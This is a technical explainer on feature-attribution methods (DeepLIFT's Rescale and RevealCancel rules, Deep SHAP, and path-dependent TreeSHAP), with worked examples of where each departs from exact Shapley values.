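Rescale can mislead when some of a neuron's inputs raise its value and others lower it. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with the minimum of two features, which a network can compute as x₁ − relu(x₁ − x₂). Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), x₁ − x₂ and its relu both go from 0 to 1, so the relu's multiplier is 1. Feature 1 gets 2 directly and −2 through the relu, which total 0. Feature 2 gets 1 through the relu. Rescale therefore gives (0, 1), as does integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along the line from the baseline to the input. The exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because the minimum stays at 0 until both features are present.

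The RevealCancel rule separates the two directions. It divides Δh into Δh⁺, the sum of the positive shares wᵢΔxᵢ, and Δh⁻, the sum of the negative ones. With h⁰ for the value of h at the baseline, it then sets

Δy⁺ = ½[g(h⁰ + Δh⁺) − g(h⁰)] + ½[g(h⁰ + Δh⁺ + Δh⁻) − g(h⁰ + Δh⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[g(h⁰ + Δh⁻) − g(h⁰)] + ½[g(h⁰ + Δh⁺ + Δh⁻) − g(h⁰ + Δh⁺)].

This is the Shapley formula for a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part. Inputs with positive shares get the multiplier Δy⁺/Δh⁺, and inputs with negative shares get Δy⁻/Δh⁻.

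In the example, Δh⁺ = 2 and Δh⁻ = −1. The positive part raises the relu by 2 if it enters first, from relu(0) to relu(2), and by 1 if it enters second, from relu(−1) to relu(1). The average is Δy⁺ = 1.5. The negative part changes nothing if it enters first and lowers the relu by 1 if it enters second, so the average is Δy⁻ = −0.5. Since the network subtracts the relu, feature 1 gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and feature 2 gets −(−0.5) = 0.5, which are the exact values.

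Shrikumar and colleagues still prefer Rescale for neurons that fire only above a threshold, when anything below the threshold is noise. They want the inputs of such a neuron to get no credit when it is silent. Rescale guarantees this, but RevealCancel doesn't, and neither do exact Shapley values. For relu(x₁ − 2x₂) at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the output is 0 at both points, so Rescale gives (0, 0). With feature 1 alone, the output would be 1, so the exact Shapley values are (0.5, −0.5), and RevealCancel gives the same result.

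The DeepLIFT experiments favored different rules for different layers. One experiment used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) to try to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6. Each method chose the pixels that it scored as most favoring the 8. Across 1,000 images, RevealCancel picked more effective pixels than Rescale and the other backpropagation methods. In the other experiment, a network had to detect two short patterns, called motifs, in simulated DNA. When the task required both motifs, Rescale occasionally missed one of them. Using RevealCancel in the last hidden layer corrected this, and keeping Rescale in the earlier convolutional layers, which scan for local patterns, reduced the noise. Both experiments tested how well the methods find influential inputs, and neither measured how close the scores were to exact Shapley values.

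### Errors in a single neuron

Both rules can be wrong even when no inputs cancel. Take the single neuron relu(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). Its output is 0 with neither feature present, 1 with only feature 1, 0 with only feature 2, and 2 with both. The exact values are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 1.5 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 1) = 0.5.

The weighted sum rises by 3 and the output by 2, so Rescale uses a multiplier of 2/3 and gives attributions of (4/3, 2/3). RevealCancel gives the same attributions because both features contribute positively to the sum, so there are no negative contributions to treat separately. Both rules divide the credit 2 to 1, in proportion to the weights. The exact Shapley values divide it 3 to 1, because only feature 1 can raise the sum above zero by itself.

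This example contradicts a recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), which claims that Deep SHAP makes no error on linear models, or on networks built only from linear layers and relus, when there is a single fixed baseline. The neuron above is one linear step followed by one relu, with one fixed baseline, and its attributions are off by 1/6 in each direction. Efficiency does hold for every such network, since the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b).

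Rescale is exact for the baseline game if each activation function behaves like a single straight line on all the values it receives from the hybrid inputs, which take some features from x and the rest from b. For a relu, this means the weighted sum must not be positive for some hybrids and negative for others. With a constant of +1 instead of −1, the neuron's sum is 1, 3, 2 or 4, so the relu leaves it unchanged and Rescale gives the correct (2, 1).

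Checking this condition requires more than the values at x and b. In the minimum example, x₁ − x₂ is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the explained input, but −1 when only feature 2 is present. For a first-layer neuron, the check still takes little computation because the lowest sum over all hybrids is h⁰ + Δh⁻ and the highest is h⁰ + Δh⁺.

Rescale can also differ from the exact Shapley values when the network as a whole is linear on the hybrids. With input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), relu(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is zero for all four hybrids because both terms compute AND, so the exact values are zero. Rescale gives (2/3, 1/3) for the first term and (1/2, 1/2) for the second, so it attributes 1/6 to feature 1 and −1/6 to feature 2.

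The attributions equal the Shapley values in other cases for simpler reasons. If only one feature differs from the baseline, it gets the whole difference in output, which is its Shapley value. If the network is a sum of separate subnetworks with one feature each, summation-to-delta fixes every attribution at its exact value. Rescale is also exact for a neuron whose shares wᵢΔxᵢ are all equal, because the features are then interchangeable.

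### The rules as partitions

In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) describe DeepLIFT's Rescale and RevealCancel rules as exact solutions of smaller games. Rescale treats a neuron's whole weighted sum as one player, while RevealCancel treats the sum's positive and negative parts as two. Both rules then divide each player's credit among its inputs in proportion to their shares of that player's total.

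*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021), a longer preprint, generalizes this to a k-partition approximation, which divides a neuron's inputs into k separate sets, computes the exact Shapley value of each set, and splits that value linearly among the inputs in the set. Rescale is the 1-partition version and RevealCancel is a 2-partition version. The number of coalitions is 2ᵏ, so finer partitions quickly require much more computation. With one set per input, the attributions are exact for that neuron.

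The boundary between the sets doesn't have to be at zero. In relu(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), the two shares are 2 and 1, so a boundary at their mean, 1.5, puts each feature in its own set and gives the exact Shapley values, 1.5 and 0.5. In 2019, Chen and colleagues tested such a variant, RevealCancelᴹᵉᵃⁿ, on the function relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100). They used a baseline of zeros and drew 100 inputs at random between −1,000 and 1,000. The variant's mean absolute difference from the exact values was much smaller than Rescale's and modestly smaller than the original RevealCancel's.

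Computing exact Shapley values for each neuron and combining them layer by layer does not guarantee exact values for a deep network. Consider relu(relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 1) at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Its output is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, so each feature's exact value is 1/3. The outer neuron outputs 1 only when the inner neuron and feature 3 are both 1, so each of them gets ½. Features 1 and 2 then split the inner neuron's ½ equally, which gives (¼, ¼, ½) even though each step is exact.

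For features between 0 and 1, the single neuron relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) computes the same function, and Rescale correctly gives each feature 1/3. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different attributions. The journal version, *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022), acknowledges this limitation. It recommends the method for debugging and for finding leads to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, it suggests running a method with axiomatic guarantees to completion or using an interpretable model.

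### Deep SHAP with a mean baseline

DeepLIFT lets the user choose the baseline. Lundberg and Lee used the mean input, E[x], and argued that DeepLIFT then approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the network is linear. They had made the same two assumptions to get from the conditional game to a baseline game. In practice, linearity is always an approximation, because a linear network would not need DeepLIFT.

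Deep SHAP also redefined the multipliers. It computes each component's Shapley values and divides each value by the difference between the corresponding input and its mean, rather than choosing a rule for each kind of component by intuition. The chain rule then combines the multipliers as before. For weighted sums and activation functions with one input, the new definition gives the same multipliers as the linear and Rescale rules.

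The new definition matters for components with several inputs, such as max pooling, which outputs the largest of a group of values. Shrikumar and colleagues had left open how to improve on the gradient for passing credit through a maximum. The gradient gives all the credit to the largest input. Lundberg and Lee describe an algorithm that sorts the inputs and computes the Shapley values of a maximum of M inputs in O(M²) time instead of O(M2ᴹ).

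Lundberg and Lee tested the idea on people with a story about three men who together earn one dollar for each question the best of them answers correctly. The men get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earn $5. The gradient assigns all $5 to the first man. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The first two men split $4 equally because either could have earned it alone, and the first man gets the last dollar because only he could add it. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the money and report that the most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods.

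They also repeated the digit-erasing test on 20 images and found that estimates closer to Shapley values did better. The SHAP values in that comparison came from Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose estimator, with 50,000 samples, so the test doesn't show how well Deep SHAP performs. The two DeepLIFT versions explained a normalized score, whereas Kernel SHAP explained the model's output.

### Averaging over many baselines

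Using the mean input as the only baseline can make even the sum of the attributions wrong. The AND model from the first example can be written as relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1). It outputs 0 at the mean input, (0.5, 0.5), so the 2017 version of Deep SHAP distributes a total of 1 and gives 0.5 to each feature. But the model's mean output is 0.4, so the marginal game distributes only 0.6.

Chen and colleagues corrected this in 2019 by running DeepLIFT once for each row of a background set and averaging the attributions. They justified this by showing that marginal Shapley values are averages of baseline Shapley values, which Merrick and Taly had also shown. In the AND example, Rescale gives the exact attributions for each of the four baselines, so the weighted average of those attributions is the exact marginal result, (0.3, 0.3).

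Averaging corrects the total but not how Rescale divides it. If the model is relu(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the data are the same, the total is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. The exact marginal values are (0.8, 0.3), and the averaged Rescale values are about (0.73, 0.37). All of the error comes from the baseline (0, 0), because in every other row at most one feature differs from the explained input. More background rows would reduce sampling error but would not remove this kind of error. Chen and colleagues therefore call the method biased for the true marginal values and say that they accept the bias in return for speed.

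To show the effect of the baseline on real images, they trained a network to 75.56% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They explained pictures of a black plane, a black horse and a black ostrich, first with an all-black image as the baseline and then with 1,000 random training images. The dark pixels that made up the objects got very little credit with the black baseline but a large share with the random ones.

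The first result, which Chen and colleagues call biased, follows from the baseline game. A black pixel has the same value in a black baseline, so replacing it with the baseline value changes nothing and its exact attribution is zero. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with integrated gradients and with IME, the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The experiment shows how much the choice of game matters, but it doesn't test how accurately Rescale solves either game.

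The background set can also represent a comparison group. In a model predicting death within 15 years, comparing a 74-year-old man with the general population put most of the emphasis on his age and gender. When he was compared with other older men, gender no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. Chen and colleagues propose forming such groups by clustering people on age and gender. In a test on 1,137 older men, they replaced features in order of attribution, using the group's mean values. Attributions using baselines from the same group identified the influential features substantially better than those using baselines from the general population. This is partly because the test itself replaces features with the group's own mean.

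Averaging over random baselines has since become common, and some studies use far fewer than 1,000. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* uses 50 for each explained input. Averaging over randomly drawn baselines approximates the marginal game, although the paper describes its target as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation.

### Chains of models

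The same backward pass can run through a series of different models. A bank might feed a credit score from one company and a fraud score from another into its own model. The generalized rescale rule of Chen and colleagues explains such a chain one stage at a time, starting from the end. Suppose output j of a stage is uⱼ, and it has already received credit ψⱼ from the later stages. Let aᵢⱼ be the attribution of that stage's input i for uⱼ. Then input i gets

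Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × ψⱼ / (uⱼ(x) − uⱼ(b)).

The rule divides each output's credit among the stage's inputs in proportion to their attributions for that output. Any attribution method works for a single stage if it satisfies efficiency, which makes the credit add up to f(x) − f(b) at every stage. The paper uses Rescale for neural networks, the closed form for linear models, and an exact marginal-game algorithm for trees.

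Each company can do its own part of the calculation without revealing its model. The bank calculates how much each of the two scores contributed and passes these amounts back to the companies, which divide them among their own features. All three have to use the same baselines.

If uⱼ is the same for x and b, the formula would divide by zero, so the paper sets the ratio to zero. Its proof that the rule is exact for chains of linear models doesn't cover this case. Suppose the first stage computes u = x₁ − x₂ and the second returns u unchanged. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the exact attributions are (1, −1), but u is 0 for both, so the rule gives each feature an attribution of 0. DeepLIFT uses the derivative when the difference is zero, which gives the correct attributions here.

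### Converting tree explanations to probabilities and losses

The generalized rescale rule also converts the tree attributions in these papers into explanations of a probability or a prediction error. Tree classifiers often add up scores in log-odds, so an algorithm can compute exact attributions for the log-odds. Probability is a nonlinear function of the log-odds alone, so the rule multiplies every log-odds attribution by the same number, the change in probability divided by the change in log-odds. This step is the Rescale rule, and it is approximate even when the tree attributions are exact.

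Two trees can reproduce the earlier logistic example if one adds 2 to the log-odds when x₁ = 1 and the other adds 4 when x₂ = 1. At (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the rule gives x₁ and x₂ probability attributions of 0.166 and 0.332, while the exact attributions are 0.198 and 0.299.

The error can be larger for a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. If the true label is positive and the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.002. The exact attributions are −0.291 and −0.400, while the rule gives −0.230 and −0.460.

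Each baseline needs its own multiplier, because the curve's average slope between the baseline and the explained input differs from one baseline to another. For a single baseline, the multiplier is positive when the output is a probability, so converting the attributions never changes the order of the features. But exact probability attributions can rank the features differently from log-odds attributions when there are more than two features.

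Explaining the loss can reveal problems that explanations of the prediction do not show. Chen and colleagues trained a tree model on health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on later ones. In two of the later survey rounds, they converted body weight from kilograms to pounds but left the model unchanged. Ordinary attributions for weight kept the same general shape as in training, but the loss attributions showed that weight was causing many errors among people with a positive label. The loss attributions did not clearly show the change among people with a negative label, because the model associates higher weight with lower risk and the inflated weights made its correct predictions more confident.

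### Ablation tests

Chen and colleagues evaluated their chain explanations by ablation, replacing the features that had the largest attributions with average values and measuring the effect on the output. They compared the rule with three methods that need only the model's outputs: Kernel SHAP, IME, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the explained input.

| Chain | Setup | Ablation result | Speed |
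|---|---|---|---|
| Image network feeding a tree model that recognizes zeros | 5 images at a time, repeated 20 times; 100 baselines; 100,000 samples for the other methods; top 10% of pixels replaced | Better than Kernel SHAP and LIME, similar to IME | About 10 times faster |
| Loss of a tree model predicting death | 1,000 people; 1,000 baselines | Best for negative attributions, close to the best for positive ones | About 100 times faster |
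| Fraud and credit scores feeding a bank's model | 1,000 applicants; 100 baselines; top 5 of 22 features replaced | Similar to Kernel SHAP and IME, much better than LIME | Several orders of magnitude faster than Kernel SHAP and IME, about 10 times faster than LIME |

The speed advantage is convincing, but the ablation results are weak evidence of accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe Kernel SHAP and IME as unbiased estimators, so with enough samples their attributions approach the exact Shapley values, whereas the rescale rule's attributions generally don't. When the rule beats Kernel SHAP in an ablation test, either Kernel SHAP had too few samples or the test rewards something other than closeness to Shapley values. In a similar comparison in the 2019 paper, the authors suspected sampling noise.

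### Operations without a rule

DeepLIFT needs a rule for every nonlinear operation, and many networks contain operations that the 2017 papers don't cover. Two widely used implementations, DeepExplainer in the SHAP library and DeepLiftShap in the PyTorch library Captum, average over a set of baselines and use Rescale for ordinary activation functions. For PyTorch operations without a rule, both fall back on the ordinary gradient, which can break efficiency.

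Suppose a network multiplies two features and the software has no rule for multiplication. At (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the gradient is 1 for each feature, so the attributions are (1, 1). They add up to 2, although the output changes by only 1, and the exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

DeepExplainer checks by default whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, and raises an error if the gap is too large. Captum reports the gap if the user asks for it. This check catches the multiplication error, but it can't catch errors in how Rescale divides a correct total. For relu(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), the incorrect attributions 4/3 and 2/3 pass the check because they add up to the correct total, 2.

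## Path-dependent TreeSHAP, 2017 to 2018, and the game it solves

A decision tree tests one feature of an input at a time, such as whether x₁ is greater than 5. Each test is called a split, and the results determine the input's path from the root to a leaf, which holds the output. Random forests average the outputs of many such trees, and gradient-boosted models add them up. Because the Shapley value is linear, an algorithm can compute attributions for each tree separately and combine them in the same way.

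TreeSHAP computes Shapley values fast enough for models with thousands of trees. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) developed it further. Researchers now call this version path-dependent TreeSHAP. It computes exact Shapley values for a game defined by the tree and the cover of each node, which is the number of training samples that reached it. When features are correlated, that game generally differs from both the marginal and the conditional game, and two trees that compute the same function can define different games.

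### Credit along a single path

Ando Saabas described an earlier method in a 2014 blog post. It gives each node the mean output of the training samples that reached it. To explain an input, it follows the input's path through the tree and credits each change in the mean to the feature the tree just split on. By 2017, XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, included this method.

With the AND model and the correlated data from the first example, the Saabas values depend on which feature the tree splits on first. If it splits on x₁ first, the mean at the input (1,1) rises from 0.4 at the root to 0.8 after the split on x₁ and to 1 after the split on x₂, so the Saabas values are (0.4, 0.2). If it splits on x₂ first, they are (0.2, 0.4).

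The order of the splits matters even when the features are independent. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) show in *Explainable AI for Trees* that splits near the root of an AND tree get much less credit than splits near the leaves. With ten independent features that each equal 1 half the time, the mean prediction doubles at every split along the path where all features equal 1, so the first feature gets about 0.001 and the last gets 0.5. The exact Shapley value of each feature is about 0.1.

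The method is also inconsistent: a feature's credit can fall when the model starts to rely on it more. The 2018 paper shows this with two models of disease risk. Model A returns 80 for a patient with both fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else, and it splits on fever first. Model B adds 10 for anyone with a cough, and it splits on cough first. A quarter of the data falls in each leaf. A patient with both symptoms gets these attributions:

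| Model | Saabas (fever, cough) | Shapley (fever, cough) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (20, 40) | (30, 30) |
| B | (40, 25) | (30, 35) |

Coughing matters more in model B than in model A, but its Saabas value drops from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the 60 points in model A, and an equal split was the most popular answer.

Saabas values are marginal contributions with the features added in the order they appear on the path. TreeSHAP averages over all orderings, which requires a value for every set of features, including sets that never occur along the path.

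### The game

TreeSHAP finds v(S) by walking down the tree from the root:

- At a split on a feature in S, it follows the branch that the explained input takes.
- At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by cover.
- At a leaf, it returns the leaf's output.

In the AND example, a tree that splits on x₁ first has three leaves. The leaf for x₁ = 0 has five training rows and an output of 0. The other five rows go to a split on x₂, which sends one row to a leaf with output 0 and four rows to a leaf with output 1.

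If neither feature is in S, the walk averages at both splits and returns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If only x₁ is in S, it goes straight to the split on x₂ and averages there, which gives 0.8. If only x₂ is in S, it averages at the root, where half the weight goes to the leaf for x₁ = 0 and the other half ends at the leaf with output 1. That gives 0.5. The attributions are therefore

φ₁ = ½(0.8 − 0.4) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.45 and φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.4) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.15.

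| Game | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Attributions (φ₁, φ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x₁ at the root | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.45, 0.15) |
| Path-dependent, x₂ at the root | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | (0.15, 0.45) |
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.3, 0.3) |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | (0.3, 0.3) |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the features in opposite orders for the two trees, even though the trees compute the same function on the same data. Neither set of values matches the marginal or conditional Shapley values. Because the trees fit the data equally well, the training software has to break a tie to choose the root, and the feature it picks gets three times as much credit as the other. In this example, the Saabas values are closer to (0.3, 0.3).

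As the table shows, the asymmetry arises because the feature at the root gets its conditional value, 0.8, and the other feature gets its marginal value, 0.5. When x₁ is known, the walk reaches the node for x₁ = 1 before it averages over x₂, so it uses only the rows with x₁ = 1. When x₂ is known, the walk averages over x₁ at the root, using all ten rows, before it reaches the split on x₂. Knowing a feature therefore affects only the weights below that feature's splits. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, describe this as a Markov assumption along the path.

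No other rule could recover the marginal or conditional game from the counts in this tree. The leaf for x₁ = 0 has five rows, but the tree doesn't record how many of them have x₂ = 1. Both the marginal v({1}) and the conditional v({2}) depend on that number.

### One factor per feature

Running the walk for every S would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP avoids this by working leaf by leaf. For a leaf with output c, each feature i on the path from the root has two factors:

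- zᵢ is the fraction of samples that go towards the leaf at the splits on i, multiplied together if there are several.
- oᵢ is 1 if the explained input goes towards the leaf at every split on i, and 0 otherwise.

The leaf's contribution to v(S) is c multiplied by oᵢ for each path feature in S and by zᵢ for each path feature outside S. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) writes the game in an equivalent product form. In the AND tree with x₁ at the root, only the leaf with output 1 contributes, with z₁ = 0.5, z₂ = 0.8 and o₁ = o₂ = 1. So v(S) is 0.4 for the empty set, 0.8 for {1}, 0.5 for {2} and 1 for {1, 2}.

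A path can split on the same feature more than once, for example at 10 and then at 5. A feature is either in S or outside it, so the algorithm merges its splits into one pair of factors. If 60% of the samples reaching the first split go towards the leaf, and 50% of those reaching the second do, the merged z is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The merged o is 1 only if the input being explained goes towards the leaf at both splits.

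Features that are not on the path never change the leaf's contribution, so they are dummies in the leaf's game. Leaving them out does not change the other features' Shapley values. If the path has d different features, the leaf's game then needs only d players, however many features the model has.

Adding feature i to S replaces zᵢ with oᵢ and leaves the other factors alone. The leaf therefore contributes

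φᵢ = c (oᵢ − zᵢ) Σ s!(d − s − 1)!/d! × Eₛ, summed over s from 0 to d − 1.

Here Eₛ is a sum over all sets of s other features on the path. Each set adds the product of its members' o factors and the z factors of the rest. The Shapley weight depends only on the size of the set, so the algorithm needs just one total for each size.

In the AND tree, feature 1 gets (1 − 0.5)(½ × 0.8 + ½ × 1) = 0.45, and feature 2 gets (1 − 0.8)(½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1) = 0.15, as before.

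### EXTEND and UNWIND

TreeSHAP keeps the totals in an array as it moves down the tree. When the path has m features, the array has entries W₀ to Wₘ. Entry Wₛ is the total for sets of size s, multiplied by the weight s!(m − s)!/(m + 1)!. The array starts with the single entry W₀ = 1.

A procedure called EXTEND adds a feature with factors z and o. Each old set produces two new ones: the same set without the feature, multiplied by z, and a set one larger with the feature, multiplied by o. If m includes the new feature, the update is

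new Wₛ = z × (m − s)/(m + 1) × old Wₛ + o × s/(m + 1) × old Wₛ₋₁,

where entries outside the old array count as zero. The fractions turn the old Shapley weights into the new ones. On the way to the AND tree's important leaf, the array goes from (1) to (0.25, 0.5) when x₁ is added, and to about (0.133, 0.217, 0.333) when x₂ is added. (The pseudocode printed in 2018 and 2019 uses the array's length before the addition instead of the length afterwards, m + 1, so anyone who implements it literally will get wrong values.)

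At each split, the algorithm follows both branches. It calls EXTEND with o = 0 on the branch the explained input does not take, because sets containing the split feature give zero weight to the leaves there.

At a leaf, the algorithm uses a separate array for each feature, covering only the other features. UNWIND produces this array by reversing EXTEND. The largest set must contain the feature, so dividing the last entry by o and the weight fraction gives the last entry of the array without the feature. UNWIND subtracts that entry's effect from the next one down and repeats this back to the start of the array. If o is 0, there is nothing to subtract, so UNWIND only rescales each entry.

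In the example, removing x₁ leaves (0.4, 0.5). These entries add up to 0.9, and multiplying by o₁ − z₁ = 0.5 gives 0.45. Removing x₂ leaves (0.25, 0.5), which add up to 0.75, and multiplying by o₂ − z₂ = 0.2 gives 0.15. When a path splits on a feature for a second time, the algorithm also uses UNWIND to remove the feature, multiplies the old factors by the new ones, and adds the feature back with EXTEND.

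Lundberg and colleagues compared the released code with a brute-force calculation for thousands of random models and data sets with fewer than 15 features. The brute-force version also computed v(S) by walking the tree, so the comparison tests whether the fast algorithm solves the path-dependent game correctly, but not how close that game is to the conditional one.

### The cost

In a tree of depth D, the array has at most D + 1 entries, so each call to EXTEND or UNWIND takes O(D) time. Each split requires a fixed number of these calls. Each leaf requires one UNWIND for each feature on its path, which takes O(D²) time in total. With L leaves per tree and T trees, the work at the leaves dominates, so the total time is O(TLD²). In a balanced tree, the depth is about log L, so the total is O(TL log² L).

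Lundberg and colleagues state that walking each tree separately for every subset of M features would take O(TLM2ᴹ) time. A set of 100 features has about 10³⁰ subsets. They report that TreeSHAP explained a prediction from an XGBoost model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds.

### Exact for its own game, biased for the conditional game

The 2018 paper defines SHAP values by the conditional game and describes the tree traversal as a way to estimate that game's v(S). The 2019 paper says that TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly, with a conditional expectation "defined using tree traversal". The values are exact for the game that the traversal defines, but not necessarily for the true conditional game.

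Other researchers initially interpreted the method differently. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) lists TreeSHAP among the conditional methods. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) gives an example in which the walk does not return the conditional expectation. The AND tree with x₁ at the root is another example, since the walk gives v({2}) = 0.5 but the conditional expectation is 0.8.

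Jerome Friedman had already used this walk in 2001 to draw partial dependence plots for trees, as *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) points out. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output when one feature is fixed and the others vary as they do in the data, regardless of the fixed value. This average is the marginal game's v(S) when S contains only that feature. Researchers have therefore used one procedure to estimate two different quantities, and it generally gives neither when the features are correlated.

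In the AND example, suppose each feature equals 1 half the time and their correlation is r. By symmetry, the two features have equal exact attributions at (1,1) in both the marginal and the conditional game. TreeSHAP gives the root feature r/4 too much and the other feature r/4 too little. The correlation in the original data is 0.6, so the error is 0.15. As r approaches 1, the root feature's attribution approaches 0.5 and the other's approaches 0, although both should approach 0.25. If r is negative, the root feature gets too little. The error does not depend on the size of the training set, so collecting more data would not reduce it.

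Amoukou and colleagues found a high estimation bias in simulations that targeted the conditional game. Aas and colleagues noted that TreeSHAP accounts for some of the dependence between features, but concluded from their simulations that it can still be very inaccurate.

As with Deep SHAP, checking that the attributions add up will not reveal this bias, because v(∅) is always the mean output over the training data and v(N) is the prediction.

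### When the games agree

When the features are independent, the marginal, conditional and path-dependent games are all the same. The path-dependent game matches the other two because the proportion of samples that take a branch doesn't depend on the splits above it, except those on the same feature. If the four inputs to the AND model are equally common, v is 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 whichever feature is at the root, and both features get 0.375.

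In a finite sample, independent features still have small accidental correlations. TreeSHAP also estimates each branch's weight from only the samples that reached the split, which may be few. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) found that averaging over the whole background set was more accurate for the marginal game even when the features were uncorrelated.

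Correlation also does no harm when each tree splits on only one feature. That feature is then the tree's only player and gets the tree's output minus its mean output, which is also its attribution in the marginal game for the training data.

A feature that no tree splits on always gets zero credit. In the removals firm example, a single split on being male is enough for the model that ignores lifting and recommends every man. TreeSHAP therefore gives lifting no credit, which matches the marginal game but not the conditional game.

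This guarantee depends on the tree's splits rather than on the function it computes. Suppose the model returns x₁, and the data are those of the AND example. A tree with a single split on x₁ gives (0.5, 0) at the input (1,1). Another tree could split on x₂ first and then on x₁ in both branches. It would return the same outputs, but v({2}) would be 0.8 and the attributions (0.35, 0.15). A training algorithm that looks for the best split would not choose x₂ here. A random forest might, because it usually chooses each split from a random subset of the features.

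### Equivalent trees, different rankings

The problem can also arise without the symmetry and ties of the AND example. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives such a case. The model has two features, each between −1 and 1. It returns 2.03 if x₂ is negative. If x₂ is positive, it returns 1 when x₁ is negative and 2 when x₁ is positive.

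| | x₁ negative | x₁ positive |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ positive | output 1, 27% of the data | output 2, 39% of the data |
| x₂ negative | output 2.03, 33% of the data | output 2.03, 1% of the data |

One tree splits on x₂ at the root and then on x₁ where x₂ is positive. The other splits on x₁ at the root and then on x₂ in both branches. The two trees return the same output for every input. For an input with x₁ negative and x₂ positive, the prediction is 1 and the mean is about 1.74, so the attributions have to add up to −0.74. Working through the games gives these attributions:

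| Game | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x₂ at the root | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, x₁ at the root | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Marginal | −0.40 | −0.35 |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks x₁ as the main reason for the low prediction with the first tree and x₂ with the second. The order flips for all inputs in this region, which holds 27% of the data. The marginal attributions are the same for both trees because the marginal game depends only on the model's outputs.

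Filom and colleagues chose their numbers so that a training algorithm could produce either tree. Algorithms that grow regression trees usually choose the split that leaves the least variance in the outputs. After the first split, the remaining variance is about 0.160 for the tree with x₂ at the root and 0.158 for the other. A slightly different training sample could therefore reverse the choice, and the explanations would change much more than the predictions.

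This could change the reason a lender gives a rejected applicant. American law requires lenders to state the main reasons for a rejection, and Filom and his co-authors, who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, mention that requirement as a motivation for studying feature attributions.

TreeSHAP can also have the inconsistency it was meant to fix in the Saabas method. Suppose the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) each have probability 0.4, while (1,1) and (0,0) each have probability 0.1. For the AND model with x₂ at the root, TreeSHAP gives x₁ an attribution of 0.6 at (1,1). If we add 0.1x₁ to the model, x₁ becomes the better first split, so a training algorithm would move it to the root. The attribution of x₁ then falls to 0.35, even though the model relies on it more. In the marginal game, it rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

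The consistency theorem still holds, because moving x₁ to the root lowers its marginal contributions in the path-dependent game. In the 2018 example with fever and coughing, moving a symptom to the root could not lower its marginal contributions, because the data were spread evenly over the leaves, which made the two symptoms independent.

### How large the errors are in practice

Liu and colleagues measured errors against the marginal game, which they consider the better target. They proved that path-dependent attributions need not converge to the marginal ones, even with unlimited data. They also trained XGBoost models on simulated data with two features correlated at 0.3. When the sample grew from 500 to 5,000, TreeSHAP's mean squared error did not shrink, while that of their own algorithm, FastPD, fell substantially.

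They then fitted an XGBoost model to each of 96 public data sets and split it into main effects of single features and interactions between features. They computed these components twice, once with v(S) from Friedman's version of the tree walk and once with v(S) from the marginal game with the full background set, and compared the average sizes of the largest ones. The results differed by more than 30% in 33 of the data sets. The comparison measures the components rather than Shapley values, which are weighted sums of them.

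The two methods also disagreed about an interaction in a model of income based on census data. The marginal version showed that being of prime working age slightly raised the predicted income of husbands but not of wives, while the tree walk showed no effect for either group.

### Why people still use it

TreeSHAP needs only the trained model and the input to be explained. The tree already contains the training counts, so users don't have to choose a background set, store it or pass it on with the model. The attributions have no sampling error, so repeating the calculation gives the same result.

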